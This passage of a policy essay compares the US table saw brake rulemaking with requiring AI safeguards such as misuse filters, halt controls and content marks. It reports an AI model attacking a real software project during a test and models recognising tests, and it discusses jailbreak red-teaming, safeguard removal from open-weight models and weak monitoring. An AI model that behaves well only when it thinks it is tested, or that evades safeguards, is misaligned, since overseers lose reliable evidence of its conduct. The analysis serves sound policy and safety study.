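# How optional safety technologies become mandatory product requirements, and what that implies for AI

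## The table saw brake and the AI safeguards it is compared with

Many product safety features begin as optional extras, and some later become legal requirements, as the sensor on garage door openers did in the United States. The table saw brake, which stops a spinning blade within milliseconds of its touching skin, has remained optional there. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, and his colleagues petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) on 15 April 2003 to require systems of this kind, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The agency proposed a rule in 2017, revised it in 2023, and withdrew it as of 29 September 2025, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). By then the brake had been on sale for almost twenty-one years.

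The argument was mostly about who should pay for the table saw brake and who should decide, rather than whether it worked. In *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission’s Proposed Mandatory Rule*, Mohorovic (2017), one of the two commissioners who voted against the 2017 proposal, accepted that the technology could dramatically reduce the injuries.

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now in a somewhat similar position to the saw makers. They use some of the available safeguards by choice, and governments have to decide which ones to require.

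### How the brake works

A table saw is a flat table with a motor-driven circular blade sticking up through it. The operator pushes the wood into the blade by hand. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) gives a staff estimate of 30,800 blade-contact injuries treated in US emergency departments in 2015, about 4,700 of them amputations. The brake acts only after a hand has touched the blade's teeth, which a blade guard is meant to prevent.

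The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and a circuit monitors it while the blade turns. Dry wood hardly changes the signal. The human body conducts electricity far better than wood and has a larger capacitance (ability to hold an electric charge), so the signal drops when a finger touches the blade. If the drop passes a set limit, the circuit triggers the brake.

According to Oregon State University's *Table Saw Training*, written for students who use these saws in the university's wood labs, the circuit then sends a surge of current that burns through a thin fuse wire holding a heavy spring in compression. The spring pushes a block of aluminium into the blade, whose teeth cut into the soft metal and bind. This takes about three to five milliseconds. At 4,000 revolutions per minute, the speed given in an early magazine account (Newsome, 2005), a blade would make only a third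 of a turn in five milliseconds, and less as the block slows it.

The blade's angular momentum swings the blade assembly below the table top, and the saw cuts power to the motor. The operator usually gets only a nick.

The brake comes as a cartridge that works only once. After it fires, the owner removes the cartridge with the blade embedded in it and fits a new cartridge and, in most cases, a new blade. SawStop, the company that Gass and his colleagues formed, says in *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) Safety Technology* that the job takes ninety seconds. A new cartridge costs $95–$130 and a blade $60–$80, according to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*. Oregon State gives a similar figure of up to $200 for the pair.

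The sensor responds to conductivity, so wet wood can trigger the brake as a finger would, and so can metal if the operator is touching it. The saw therefore has a bypass mode that turns the brake off for such cuts. The brake becomes active again once the operator switches off the saw and the blade stops. The brake also does not prevent kickback, in which the blade catches the wood and throws it back at the operator. Oregon State University ranks kickback as the most common table saw accident. The brake still fires if kickback drags a hand into the blade, but it does not protect the operator from being hit by the wood.

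Gass's brake is one form of what CPSC calls active injury mitigation (AIM), which means detecting contact or near contact with the body, then stopping or withdrawing the blade. In 2016 Bosch, a German toolmaker, released a saw that sensed contact the same way but used a small combustion charge, like the one in a car's air bag, to fire a piston that knocked the blade below the table, where it coasted to a stop. The Felder Group later built a system that uses an electrical field around the blade to sense an approaching hand. It then reverses the polarity of one of two strong magnets, so that they repel each other and throw the blade downward before the hand touches it. The distinction between the brake and AIM matters for any mandate because regulators can require AIM without specifying which device provides it.

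### The agencies, the trade group and the dates

CPSC, the federal agency for consumer product hazards, can write mandatory standards. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must first find that a rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. If the industry has already adopted a voluntary standard for the same hazard, CPSC must also find either that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or that too few companies will comply with it. The common description of CPSC as independent now needs qualifying, because President Trump fired three of its commissioners in May 2025 and an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed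 by judge* (2026).

The voluntary standard for table saws, UL 987, comes from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US body that writes safety standards and whose sister company tests products against them. UL 987 has never required AIM, but CPSC recounts that a revision called for modular blade guards on all table saws by January 2010. These guards have separate pieces, so a user can remove only the one that is in the way.

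The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the large manufacturers' trade group, has nine member companies, five of which make table saws. Their brands include DeWalt, Milwaukee, Ryobi and Bosch. PTI opposed the CPSC rule throughout, mainly arguing that the guards in the voluntary standard were working. PTI's figures come from companies that would have had to redesign their saws, and SawStop stood to sell or license the remedy, so neither side's figures should be taken on trust.

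In *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, Adler (2017), who voted for the proposed rule, describes how the device began. Gass, a patent attorney and hobby woodworker with a doctorate in physics, built a prototype in 1999 and tested it on hot dogs, then on his own finger, which needed a plaster. In July 2001 CPSC's chairman gave SawStop a safety commendation, and CPSC (2001) announced that staff were asking UL to revise its saw standards now that the technology was "available and feasible".

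When SawStop petitioned the government to require the brake, the technology was available only in the sense that a working system existed. Nobody could yet buy a saw that had it. After licensing talks with the big makers failed, Gass and his colleagues built their own saw. It went on sale for $2,500 in November 2004, nineteen months after the petition, and had sold about 1,000 units by the middle of 2005, by Newsome's account.

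The CPSC voted to grant the petition on 11 July 2006, according to its *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*, but such a vote only commits the agency to take the matter up, and it didn't open a rulemaking for another five years. In the meantime, a jury awarded damages to Carlos Osorio, an injured floor installer. The trial judge, Gorton, dates the award to 4 March 2010 in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*.

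| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Gass develops the brake | Adler |
| 15 April 2003 | Gass and colleagues petition CPSC | CPSC |
| November 2004 | SawStop sells its first saw | Newsome |
| 4 March 2010 | Jury finds for Osorio against the maker of a saw without the brake | Gorton |
| 11 October 2011 | CPSC publishes an advance notice and opens a rulemaking | CPSC |
| 12 May 2017 | CPSC publishes a proposed rule | CPSC |
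| 1 November 2023 | CPSC publishes a revised proposal | CPSC |
| 29 September 2025 | CPSC withdraws the proposal | Federal Register |

The CPSC could try again, but it would have to publish a new proposed rule. It regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

### Optional, required in practice, required by law

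A safeguard is optional when a manufacturer can leave it off and lose only the customers who wanted it. The table saw brake has been optional for most of its history. According to the Power Tool Institute, a SawStop jobsite saw sells for $1,300–$1,600, compared with $400–$650 for other professional portable saws, and people who want the brake pay the difference.

Mohorovic argued that a spinning blade is about as obvious a hazard as a consumer product can have, that buyers know how to reduce the risk, and that they could already buy a safer saw at a higher price. If most of them declined it, he thought they were making an informed choice and the government had no failure to correct. Adler replied that buyers can know a blade might cut them without knowing how likely that is, and that the rest of society bears roughly $1 billion a year of the cost of injuries through insurance premiums, taxes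 and unemployment payments.

Mohorovic's argument is strongest when the person who chose the saw is also the person at risk from it. That is probably true in most cases, since CPSC's 2015 estimates place 67 percent of the injuries at home, with the location of nearly all the rest unknown. It was not true of Osorio, whose employer bought the saw at Home Depot for $179, as appeals judge Torruella (2011) noted in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, or of the high school student in Adler's statement who lost two fingers while helping his woodshop teacher.

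A safeguard is required in practice when no law requires it but a maker who leaves it off faces other consequences. A large customer may refuse to buy the product, an insurer may charge more or decline cover, or a court may award damages to the next person injured. Oregon State University chose saws with the brake for its wood labs, so students who train there use them regardless of what the law allows elsewhere.

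Without a federal rule, the modular blade guard spread much further than the brake did. UL 987 called for the guard, and PTI says its members introduced more than seven million saws with the new guards between 2007 and 2021. PTI estimated that 80 percent of the bench saws sold in 2017 had the new guards and riving knives (curved plates behind the blade that reduce kickback), but only 33 percent of contractor saws and 25 percent of cabinet saws, the heaviest type, had them. UL 987 did not call for the brake. The Osorio verdict might have pushed manufacturers to adopt it, but when Torruella upheld the verdict in October 2011, none of the major manufacturers had adopted SawStop's system, which Gass had shown to Ryobi as early as 2000.

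A safeguard is mandatory when the law requires every product sold to have it or to match the level of safety it provides. CPSC's proposals took the second form. They would have limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the spinning blade at one metre per second. At that speed, the saw would have had roughly 3.5 milliseconds after contact to stop the blade or move it out of the way. Makers could have done this with an aluminium block, a piston or a pair of magnets. State legislatures could have imposed a similar requirement, but bills in California and Illinois stalled, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*.

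Even a legal requirement takes time to reach people. Owners cannot add SawStop's system to a saw they already have, and a cabinet saw lasts 24 years on average. If the 2017 proposal had become law at once, many unprotected saws would still have been running in the 2040s.

### Five AI safeguards

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or other output. Companies build products such as chatbots on these models. Each of the following safeguards is part of the model, the product or the release process.

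- Misuse filters are software that detects and blocks requests to an AI model, or answers from it, that would help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. They often run as separate programs alongside the model, so a person who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, can simply leave them out.
- Crisis response in a chatbot means recognising signs that a user may be about to harm themselves or someone else, and then changing course, for example by giving the number of a helpline. Age checks estimate or verify whether a user is a minor, so that the company can apply stricter limits to the conversation.
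- Content marks are machine-readable signals in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that show where the material came from. A developer can weave the mark into the content itself, as a watermark, or attach it to the file as a signed record.
- Testing by outsiders before release means that people who do not work for the developer examine a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. How much it protects anyone depends on the access the testers get and on whether the developer has to act on what they find.
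- A halt control lets a person stop an AI system while it is running, including one that is carrying out a long task on its own. To be of use it has to end the system's actions on other computers and accounts as well as its replies on the screen.

Of these safeguards, misuse filters work most like the brake. Both monitor a signal and react when it crosses a threshold, and both sometimes react to the wrong thing. The brake can fire on wet wood, and a filter may block a biologist's legitimate question about a virus. But a circuit can measure a physical difference between flesh and dry wood, and nobody tries to get a finger past the sensor, whereas someone planning an attack can reword a request until it looks like the biologist's. A regulator can therefore test a saw fairly with a fixed probe moving at a fixed speed, but would learn much less about a filter from a similarly fixed test.

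The halt control is closer to the saw's paddle switch, which an Oregon State student can bump with a knee to turn the saw off. Unlike the brake, the paddle helps only if a person notices the trouble in time and decides to use it. Outside testing resembles the work of UL's sister company, which examines a product before it goes on sale, and has no counterpart among the saw's parts.

The safeguards also differ in whom they protect, which matters for Mohorovic's argument that buyers should be left to choose. Crisis response protects the user, but the user may be a child or in no state to weigh risks. Misuse filters and content marks mostly protect people who did not choose the product, such as the victim of a forged video or the people an attacker might poison. On this point, advocates of mandatory filters have an easier argument than SawStop had.

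AI safeguards can also have an advantage in timing when a company runs the model on its own computers, because a new filter can reach every user as soon as the company switches it on. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded are more like the old cabinet saws, because a later rule can govern new releases but does not add safeguards to existing copies.

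## Showing that a safeguard works

Anyone who wants a safeguard required has to prove that the product is hurting people and that the safeguard would prevent much of that harm when ordinary people use it. CPSC could prove the first for table saws because it counts injuries independently of the manufacturers. The second was harder to prove, mostly because of the blade guard, the industry's own remedy. The law required CPSC to show that the guard was not enough, but the agency's best study suggested that it worked very well.

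### Counting the injuries

CPSC takes its figures from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a sample of emergency departments chosen to represent the country. Each injury record includes a product code and the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and injured body part. For 2021, the sample included 655 table saw blade injuries, from which CPSC estimated 30,000 nationwide, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24,100 to 35,900.

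From 2010 to 2021 the yearly estimate stayed between 29,500 and 34,600. Staff fitted a line through the twelve years and found no significant slope (p = 0.44, so if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep 44 percent of the time). They found no trend in amputations or hospital admissions either. Injuries per 10,000 saws in use also showed no trend, but this rate is noisy. It fell from its highest value in the series, 39.1 in 2020, to its lowest, 29.9, in 2021.

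Ordinary NEISS records do not show what type of saw cut the patient or whether its guard was on. CPSC had to follow up with patients to find out, and its *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) describes two attempts that failed. In a study covering 2014 and 2015, contractors interviewed patients by telephone, and statisticians later noticed that the answers depended on the interviewer. In a second study, in 2016, staff could not identify the saw type in 62 percent of completed investigations.

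The 2017 Special Study did better. CPSC field staff investigated the cases, and experts identified the type of saw from its model, weight and photographs. The study estimated that emergency departments treated 26,501 blade injuries that year, 96.4 percent of them to fingers. Amputations made up 10.7 percent and fractures 20.6 percent. After comparing the hospitals' diagnoses with the investigators' notes, the experts raised the share of amputations to 13.3 percent. The ordinary NEISS estimate for that year was higher, at 31,300, but the study's figure falls within the NEISS estimate's confidence interval.

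Emergency departments treat only some of the injured. CPSC uses a statistical model to estimate the rest, and for 2017 it added 22,675 people treated in doctors' offices, clinics and other settings. The agency based its cost estimates on the resulting total of 49,176.

### Whether the modular guard worked

The Special Study also let staff compare saws that had the older one-piece guard with saws that had the modular guard, which the voluntary standard has required since 2010.

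| 2017 Special Study | Saws with the older guard | Saws with the modular guard |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated blade injuries | 17,800 | 3,200 |
| Estimated saws in use | about 3.0 million | 3.9 million |
| Injuries per 10,000 saws | 60.76 | 8.19 |
| Guard not in use when the injury happened | 91 of 102 cases | 22 of 25 cases |

These rates differ by a factor of 7.4, and CPSC's 2023 proposal gives the ratio as 7.19. Taken at face value, this would mean that the modular guard cuts risk by about 85 percent, roughly what CPSC expected from active injury mitigation (AIM). The guard would then already provide much of the benefit of requiring AIM, at no extra cost.

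But if the guard had caused a difference of that size, emergency rooms should have seen table saw injuries fall by roughly half as the new saws spread. By 2017 more than half of the saws in use had modular guards, and the study's rates imply that there would have been about twice as many injuries if every saw had still had the old guard and the old risk. A fall of that size would stand out even in hospital data as noisy as NEISS, but it didn't happen. In 2019 CPSC staff wrote that they were "unable to explain" the conflict.

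Some of the gap may come from errors in the estimated numbers of saws in use. Staff had no direct count, so they relied on sales figures and average lifespans, partly supplied by the Power Tool Institute. They estimated 6.9 million saws for the Special Study, but in 2023 the agency put the number in use in 2017 at 8.2 million. Investigators also could not tell which guard had come with the saw in 19.6 percent of the injuries. If all of those saws had modular guards, the ratio would drop from about seven to 2.8. If the larger count of saws is also right and all the extra saws were old ones, the ratio would be a little under two. A gap remains even under these extreme assumptions, so counting errors probably explain only part of it.

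Cautious buyers could be part of the explanation. CPSC pointed out that the study did not show whether people who bought the newer saws were already more safety-conscious. If they were, they would have had fewer accidents with either guard, and replacing their saws would leave the national total flat. Hours of use also matter, since a saw that runs every day has more chances to injure someone than one used twice a year. Gass and PTI, who disagreed on most other points, both told the agency to measure risk by exposure.

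Guard removal is the explanation that best fits the flat trend. When CPSC (2016) published a survey it had commissioned, it noted that any guard depends on the operator's willingness to use it. In that survey, 80 percent of respondents said some circumstances require removing the guard. Twenty-eight percent said they sometimes worked without it, 17 percent often and 14 percent always. An earlier CPSC survey of injuries in 2007 and 2008 found that no guard was in place in 65.7 percent of cases, mostly because someone had removed it for convenience.

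The Special Study's figures on removal cover only people who got hurt, so they don't show how often users in general remove the guard. The guard was off in 89 percent of the injuries involving old saws and 88 percent of those involving modular ones, and CPSC took this as evidence that people remove both kinds about equally. But if a guard prevented every accident while it was on, every injured person would have had it off, even if few users removed it. To learn how well the guard works, staff would have needed to know how often uninjured users leave it off, and the study did not collect that information. The modular figure is also based on only 25 cases.

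The Power Tool Institute (PTI) reads the same study as confirmation that the voluntary standard works. It says injuries fell 9.3 percent, from an average of 37,243 a year in 2002–2006 to 33,791 in 2016–2021, and credits the modular guard. It adds that old saws take decades to disappear, so contractor saws will not all have the new guard until at least 2041, and cabinet saws not until 2060 or later. PTI's averages are higher than CPSC's blade-contact estimates for the same years and look like counts of all table saw injuries. Turnover is indeed slow, and a modest benefit from the guard is quite plausible. But a 9 percent fall is much smaller than the halving that a sevenfold difference implies, so PTI cannot easily rely on both numbers.

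Consumer Reports (2024), the consumer testing organisation, took the flat trend as proof that the industry's measures had failed. That also somewhat overstates the data, which cannot rule out a small improvement. The modular guard probably helps a bit, and most of the sevenfold difference probably comes from who owned the saws and how staff counted them.

In 2019 the agency's staff proposed to settle the question with a second study of injured people and a simultaneous survey of table saw users in general. They thought no rule could advance without this kind of information. The 2023 proposal still rested on the Special Study and three more years of hospital data. In it, CPSC argued that the trend deserved more weight than a one-year snapshot, and that tens of thousands of injuries a year were too many whichever guard was better. These arguments are reasonably good evidence that a problem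 remained, but weaker evidence of how much AIM would add.

### A rubber finger at one metre per second

Testing the brake was much simpler, because a laboratory can reproduce the accident. UL's *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2015) describes the injury by how fast the hand approaches the blade and how deep the blade cuts before it stops or moves away. It sets the boundary between simple and complex cuts at 4 millimetres below the skin's surface. Simple cuts generally heal without complications after home care or a routine visit to an emergency department, while complex cuts need more serious treatment.

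The outer layer of skin is about 0.5 millimetres thick, and CPSC's probe represents the flesh under it. Subtracting that thickness from 4 millimetres gives the 3.5 millimetre limit in the proposed rule.

The probe is a small block of conductive silicone rubber, which a computer-controlled arm pushes into the spinning blade at one metre per second. Rubber alone would not reproduce a person's electrical effect, so staff connected the probe to a circuit of capacitors and resistors that imitates the human body. Specifying this circuit took some work because suitable measurements of the body's electrical properties were scarce (UL, 2017). Staff ran the test at ten levels of capacitance and once more with the circuit shorted. The levels started at 50 picofarads, the least a body should have and therefore the hardest to detect.

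CPSC reports that over these eleven runs the SawStop saw cut the probe to a depth of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres, and Bosch's saw cut it to 1.8 to 2.5. Both passed every time. SawStop's smallest saw, which weighs 68 pounds, also passed. The evidence for battery-powered saws is weaker. Staff fitted a SawStop cartridge to a 33-pound cordless saw and fired it remotely. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch and survived. This shows that a light frame can withstand the shock, but it didn't test whether the saw could sense contact.

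The makers had several objections to the probe:

- Bosch noticed that the word "radial" in the 2017 draft would have let a maker bring the probe in at a flattering angle. CPSC agreed and rewrote the requirement as a frontal approach with the blade at its full height, where the cuts are deepest.
- Bosch and PTI said that a square probe touches the blade over a smaller area than a round finger does, so the saw might detect it late and cut too deep. CPSC replied that the saws passed anyway, that fingertips are not always cylindrical, and that a tester could use a round probe.
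- Bosch also worried that a metal probe wired to earth would be easier to detect than a person. Staff answered that the body circuit determines nearly all of the electrical effect, whatever the probe is made of.
- PTI wanted tests at higher speeds, where injuries are worse. UL's own draft requirement had specified three approach speeds, as CPSC noted in 2015.

The last of these is the most serious. Staff found that the depth of cut rises linearly with speed, and concluded that one test speed was enough because results at other speeds could be predicted from it. That justifies testing at a single speed, but not the choice of one metre per second. CPSC based that choice partly on data from Gass, which put the hand's speed in accidents at no more than about 0.37 metres per second, and partly on the Special Study, in which about 57 percent of cases did not involve the blade pulling the hand in.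 The agency accepted that kickback can move a hand faster than the test does, and that the user could then need surgery even with a working brake.

### From the laboratory to the workshop

Tests with a probe show what happens when the sensor is on and the hand arrives at the expected speed. For evidence from real use, CPSC had SawStop's records of more than 7,000 activations. The company said none of them involved a severe injury. SawStop had an interest in saying so, but if thousands of customers had lost fingers on a saw sold to prevent that, people would probably have heard about it.

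The bigger limitation is that the records cover only occasions when the brake fired. They leave out injuries that happened while the saw was coasting, switched off, or in bypass mode, which turns off the brake. In CPSC's earlier surveys, 2 to 6 percent of injuries happened with the motor off or the blade just switched off. The agency said it could not quantify these gaps precisely and assumed that AIM would eliminate 90 percent of injury costs.

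PTI calculated from SawStop's sales and reported blade contacts that SawStop users touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users, and suggested that this is because they feel safe and leave the guard off. The comparison is probably unfair, because a SawStop brake ruins its cartridge when it fires, even if the user needs only a plaster, whereas a small nick on an ordinary saw may never be recorded. Even if PTI is right, a brake that prevents more than four out of five severe injuries would still leave users with fewer severe injuries from blade contact after five times as many contacts. They would still face the extra risk of kickback and flying splinters that comes from leaving the guard off.

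Users can turn off the saw's brake with bypass mode, much as they can remove a guard. Several people who commented on the 2017 proposal thought some users might do so to avoid false activations. CPSC answered that most users would have little reason to, which is in some tension with its argument that users routinely defeat guards. But a guard stays off until someone puts it back, while the brake comes back on by itself the next time the saw starts. A safeguard that turns itself back on will probably stay in use more than one that users must remember to restore, though CPSC had no good figures on bypass use to confirm this.

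### Looking for the AI equivalent of the probe

The finger probe works as a regulatory test because its pass mark is based on medicine, the test is the same for every saw, and a saw cannot adapt to it. AI safeguards can meet some of these conditions, and the halt control comes closest to meeting them all.

A tester could give an AI agent a long task that involves several computers and accounts, press the stop button at an unannounced moment, and measure how long it takes until the last action ends. The tester would also check for anything left running. A regulator would still have to decide how long a delay is acceptable, which depends on whether the agent is sorting email or moving money.

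Misuse filters have had more demanding tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. A small detector that takes little compute monitors every exchange while the model is writing, and a separate AI model, trained for the purpose, makes a more careful judgement. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, in this case eight. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

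The filter's drawbacks were small. It refused 0.05 percent of the requests in Anthropic's production traffic, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests blocked should be lower. The filter needed 3.5 percent as much added computing as the previous version. That figure compares two filters and doesn't directly measure how much computing filtering adds to running the model.

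This is good evidence, and much better than a demonstration on a few bad prompts, but it supports a mandate less firmly than the saw tests do, for two reasons. First, UL had a medical reason for setting its limit at 4 millimetres, whereas half the detail of an unfiltered answer is a convenient threshold with no known connection to whether an attack would succeed. A person who already knows most of a procedure might need only a small part of the answer. Second, the mechanical arm pushes equally hard at every saw, while a failure to find a jailbreak depends on who was looking and for how long. A regulator could partly deal with this by requiring a fixed number of hours of work by attackers of a stated skill, with new people each time. It would then learn how much effort it takes to defeat the filter, which is arguably what it wants to know.

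The natural way to test content marks is to compress, crop, re-record or reword marked images, recordings and text, then count how many marks a detector still finds. The tester also has to run the same detector on unmarked material, because a mark that survives every edit is useless if the detector also finds it in ordinary photographs. Marks attached to a file as a signed record will do badly on some of these edits, since a screenshot makes a new file without the record. Marks embedded in the content itself should do better against routine compression and cropping. Text is harder, because rewording changes the word choices that carry the mark.

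A high score on such a list would support a claim about labelling honest material, but it would be very little evidence that the detector catches forgeries. Like the finger probe, a test of ordinary edits covers accidents. A forger removes the mark deliberately and can keep trying until the detector no longer finds it, or can use a model that never added one. A regulator should therefore ask for separate results on ordinary edits and on forgery.

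Age checks are fairly easy to test on people whose ages the tester already knows. The useful measures are the share of minors who pass as adults and the share of adults wrongly treated as minors. Crisis response is harder to test. Clinicians could write conversations in which a simulated user gradually shows signs of suicidal intent, then grade the model's replies. The conversations need to be long, because a model that responds well to a blunt statement may miss a hint in an hour-long conversation. But the grades only measure the quality of the replies. Finding out whether a helpline number given by a chatbot prevents deaths would require follow-up studies of real users.

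Outside testing is itself a safeguard and can also fail. One way to check it would be to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the testers find it. The current evidence is mostly a record of what testers concluded and whether they were willing to disagree with the company.

In its first public risk report of 2026, dated February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material from Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. METR also assessed the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its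 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's separate claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

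Evidence that a model is too weak to cause harm is an uncomfortable basis for a mandate. It is a bit like approving a saw because its motor is too weak to cut through bone. The finding may be correct, but it provides little evidence about whether the safeguard works, and it no longer applies when the next, stronger model arrives.

### Models that recognise a test, and owners who remove the safeguard

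Unlike a saw, some AI models can tell a test from real use, or at least they sometimes write that they think they are being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed the scenario with other models. It reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

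The improvement could be genuine, or the models could be behaving well because the scenarios look like tests. The attack rate alone cannot show which. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, compare results with behaviour in ordinary use, or check whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, though a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The problem is greatest for the halt control and outside testing, since both depend on how the model behaves. It matters less for a filter that runs as a separate program and has nothing to gain from passing, and hardly at all for a content mark.

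Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, much as they can take the blade guard off a saw. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the separate filter and delete the code that adds a content mark. Many developers also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals at far less cost than building a model from scratch. Testing the model only as released would therefore miss the relevant users, who are the ones that remove its safeguards.

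So the tester should first try seriously to remove the protection, then measure what the altered model can do. Developers might pass this test by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a user would then have to add the knowledge, not just uncover it. An open-weight model has no equivalent of the brake switching itself back on.

### Incident reports instead of hospital data

AI has no equivalent of the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects data on product-related injuries from hospital emergency departments. When someone arrives with a cut hand, the hospital can record that a saw was involved, whether or not anyone blames the manufacturer. Nobody routinely records that a suicide attempt followed a chatbot conversation or that a fraud involved a forged voice, and fraud victims often don't know the voice was forged.

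The AI Incident Database and the incidents monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both rely mostly on news reports. They are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur but poor for measuring trends, because the count rises when journalists become more interested and there is no matching figure for how much people used the product. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. That category is aimed at catastrophic dangers and excludes most of the harm that crisis response or content marks are meant to reduce.

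The companies hold the rest of the evidence, and the saw makers' experience is a reason to treat it with caution. PTI says that its members, who make more than half of the bench saws on the market, reported 25 blade injuries on such saws over six years. CPSC's Special Study estimated that emergency rooms treated about 16,100 bench-saw injuries in 2017 alone. The difference is more likely to exist because people who cut themselves go to a hospital and don't write to the manufacturer than because the agency was overcounting, which was PTI's explanation. An AI company that counts only the complaints it receives may also be undercounting the harm its product causes.

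For some AI harms, even a perfect reporting system would provide evidence too late. A filter against biological weapons is meant to prevent attacks so rare and destructive that nobody should wait for enough of them to measure a trend, and a year without attacks would be weak evidence that the filter had stopped any. Advocates of such filters will have to rely on tests of what attackers can get from a model and an argument about what they would do with it. Harms from chatbots and forged media are common enough to count. A system that sampled cases from hospitals, schools or fraud reports, and recorded whether AI was involved in each, could start producing a baseline before anyone writes a rule.

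## Weighing the cost against the harm prevented

A safeguard can work and still cost more than the harm it prevents. In its 2023 proposal, CPSC estimated that requiring active injury mitigation (AIM) would have a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Corrected for an error, those figures are about 12 percent lower. The estimated benefits still exceed the costs by a wide margin, but the size of that margin depends heavily on how CPSC valued pain.

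### The calculation for one bench saw

Bench saws are the light, portable models that make up about 79 percent of sales. A mandate is hardest to justify for them because the cheapest cost around $130, and AIM would more than double that price.

CPSC estimated that injuries on bench saws cost $2.198 billion a year in medical bills, lost work, and pain and suffering. With 5.35 million bench saws in use, that is $411 per saw per year. A bench saw lasts about ten years, and CPSC discounted later years at 3 percent, which treats a dollar of harm a year from now as worth about 97 cents today. Ten years of injuries then cost $3,503 per saw. CPSC assumed that AIM would prevent 90 percent of that cost, or $3,153 per saw.

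The cost of the rule has three parts:

- Manufacturing adds $193 to $651 per saw. The low figure comes from a SawStop forecast and the high one is the midpoint of a range from the Power Tool Institute (PTI), both adjusted for inflation, so each side of the dispute supplied one end.
- Replacement cartridges and blades add $118 over the saw's life. This assumes that the brake fires once in nine years, which is SawStop's estimate from its cartridge sales.
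- Lost sales add $26 to $462. Some people would give up on buying a saw at the higher price, and they lose whatever the saw was worth to them beyond its old price. CPSC spread that loss over the saws that would still sell. It expected sales of all table saws to fall by 17 to 50 percent, and its figures for bench saws alone imply 19 to 57 percent.

| Bench saw | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
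| Injury cost over ten years | $3,503 | $3,503 |
| Benefit at 90 percent effectiveness | $3,153 | $3,153 |
| Cost of the rule | $338 | $1,210 |
| Net benefit per saw | $2,815 | $1,943 |

In its summary table, however, CPSC subtracted the costs from $3,503, as if AIM prevented every injury, although the text of the same notice assumes 90 percent. It made the same slip for the other two types of saw. Redoing the subtraction and multiplying by expected sales gives these totals:

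| Net benefit from one year's sales | As published | At 90 percent effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Bench saws | $504–1,327 million | $427–1,180 million |
| Contractor saws | $241–365 million | $209–325 million |
| Cabinet saws | $536–629 million | $476–563 million |
| All table saws | $1.28–2.32 billion | $1.11–2.07 billion |

A commissioner also used the uncorrected $2.32 billion figure for the headline of a statement, CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*.

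The mistake doesn't change the conclusion that the rule's benefits exceed its costs. To cover its cost on a bench saw, AIM would have to prevent only about 10 percent of injury costs at the low cost estimate and 35 percent at the high one. CPSC also tried 70 percent effectiveness and reported net benefits of "$272.92 per bench saw", which would make the rule look marginal. That figure is the total for all bench saws, in millions of dollars, at the high cost estimate. Across the three saw types, net benefits total about $776 million a year.

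PTI disputed CPSC's estimates of the yearly cost of replacement parts, which were $11 in 2017 and $14 in 2023, and put it at $36. CPSC then wrote that PTI's figure could push costs above benefits, but CPSC's own tables don't support this. An extra $22 a year comes to less than $200 over ten years. PTI now says that the brake fires more than once a year, which is hard to reconcile with its $36 estimate. Even one firing a year, at PTI's prices for cartridges and blades, would bring the total cost to between $1,540 and $2,880, before any further loss of sales. The top of that range is close to the benefit but still below it.

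### How much is a finger worth?

Pain and suffering make up 69 percent of CPSC's estimate of injury costs. When a patient is treated in an emergency department and sent home, the injury costs $34,311 on average, including $30,211 for pain and suffering. Amputations are about 9 percent of injuries but 55 percent of the total cost, at roughly $490,000 each.

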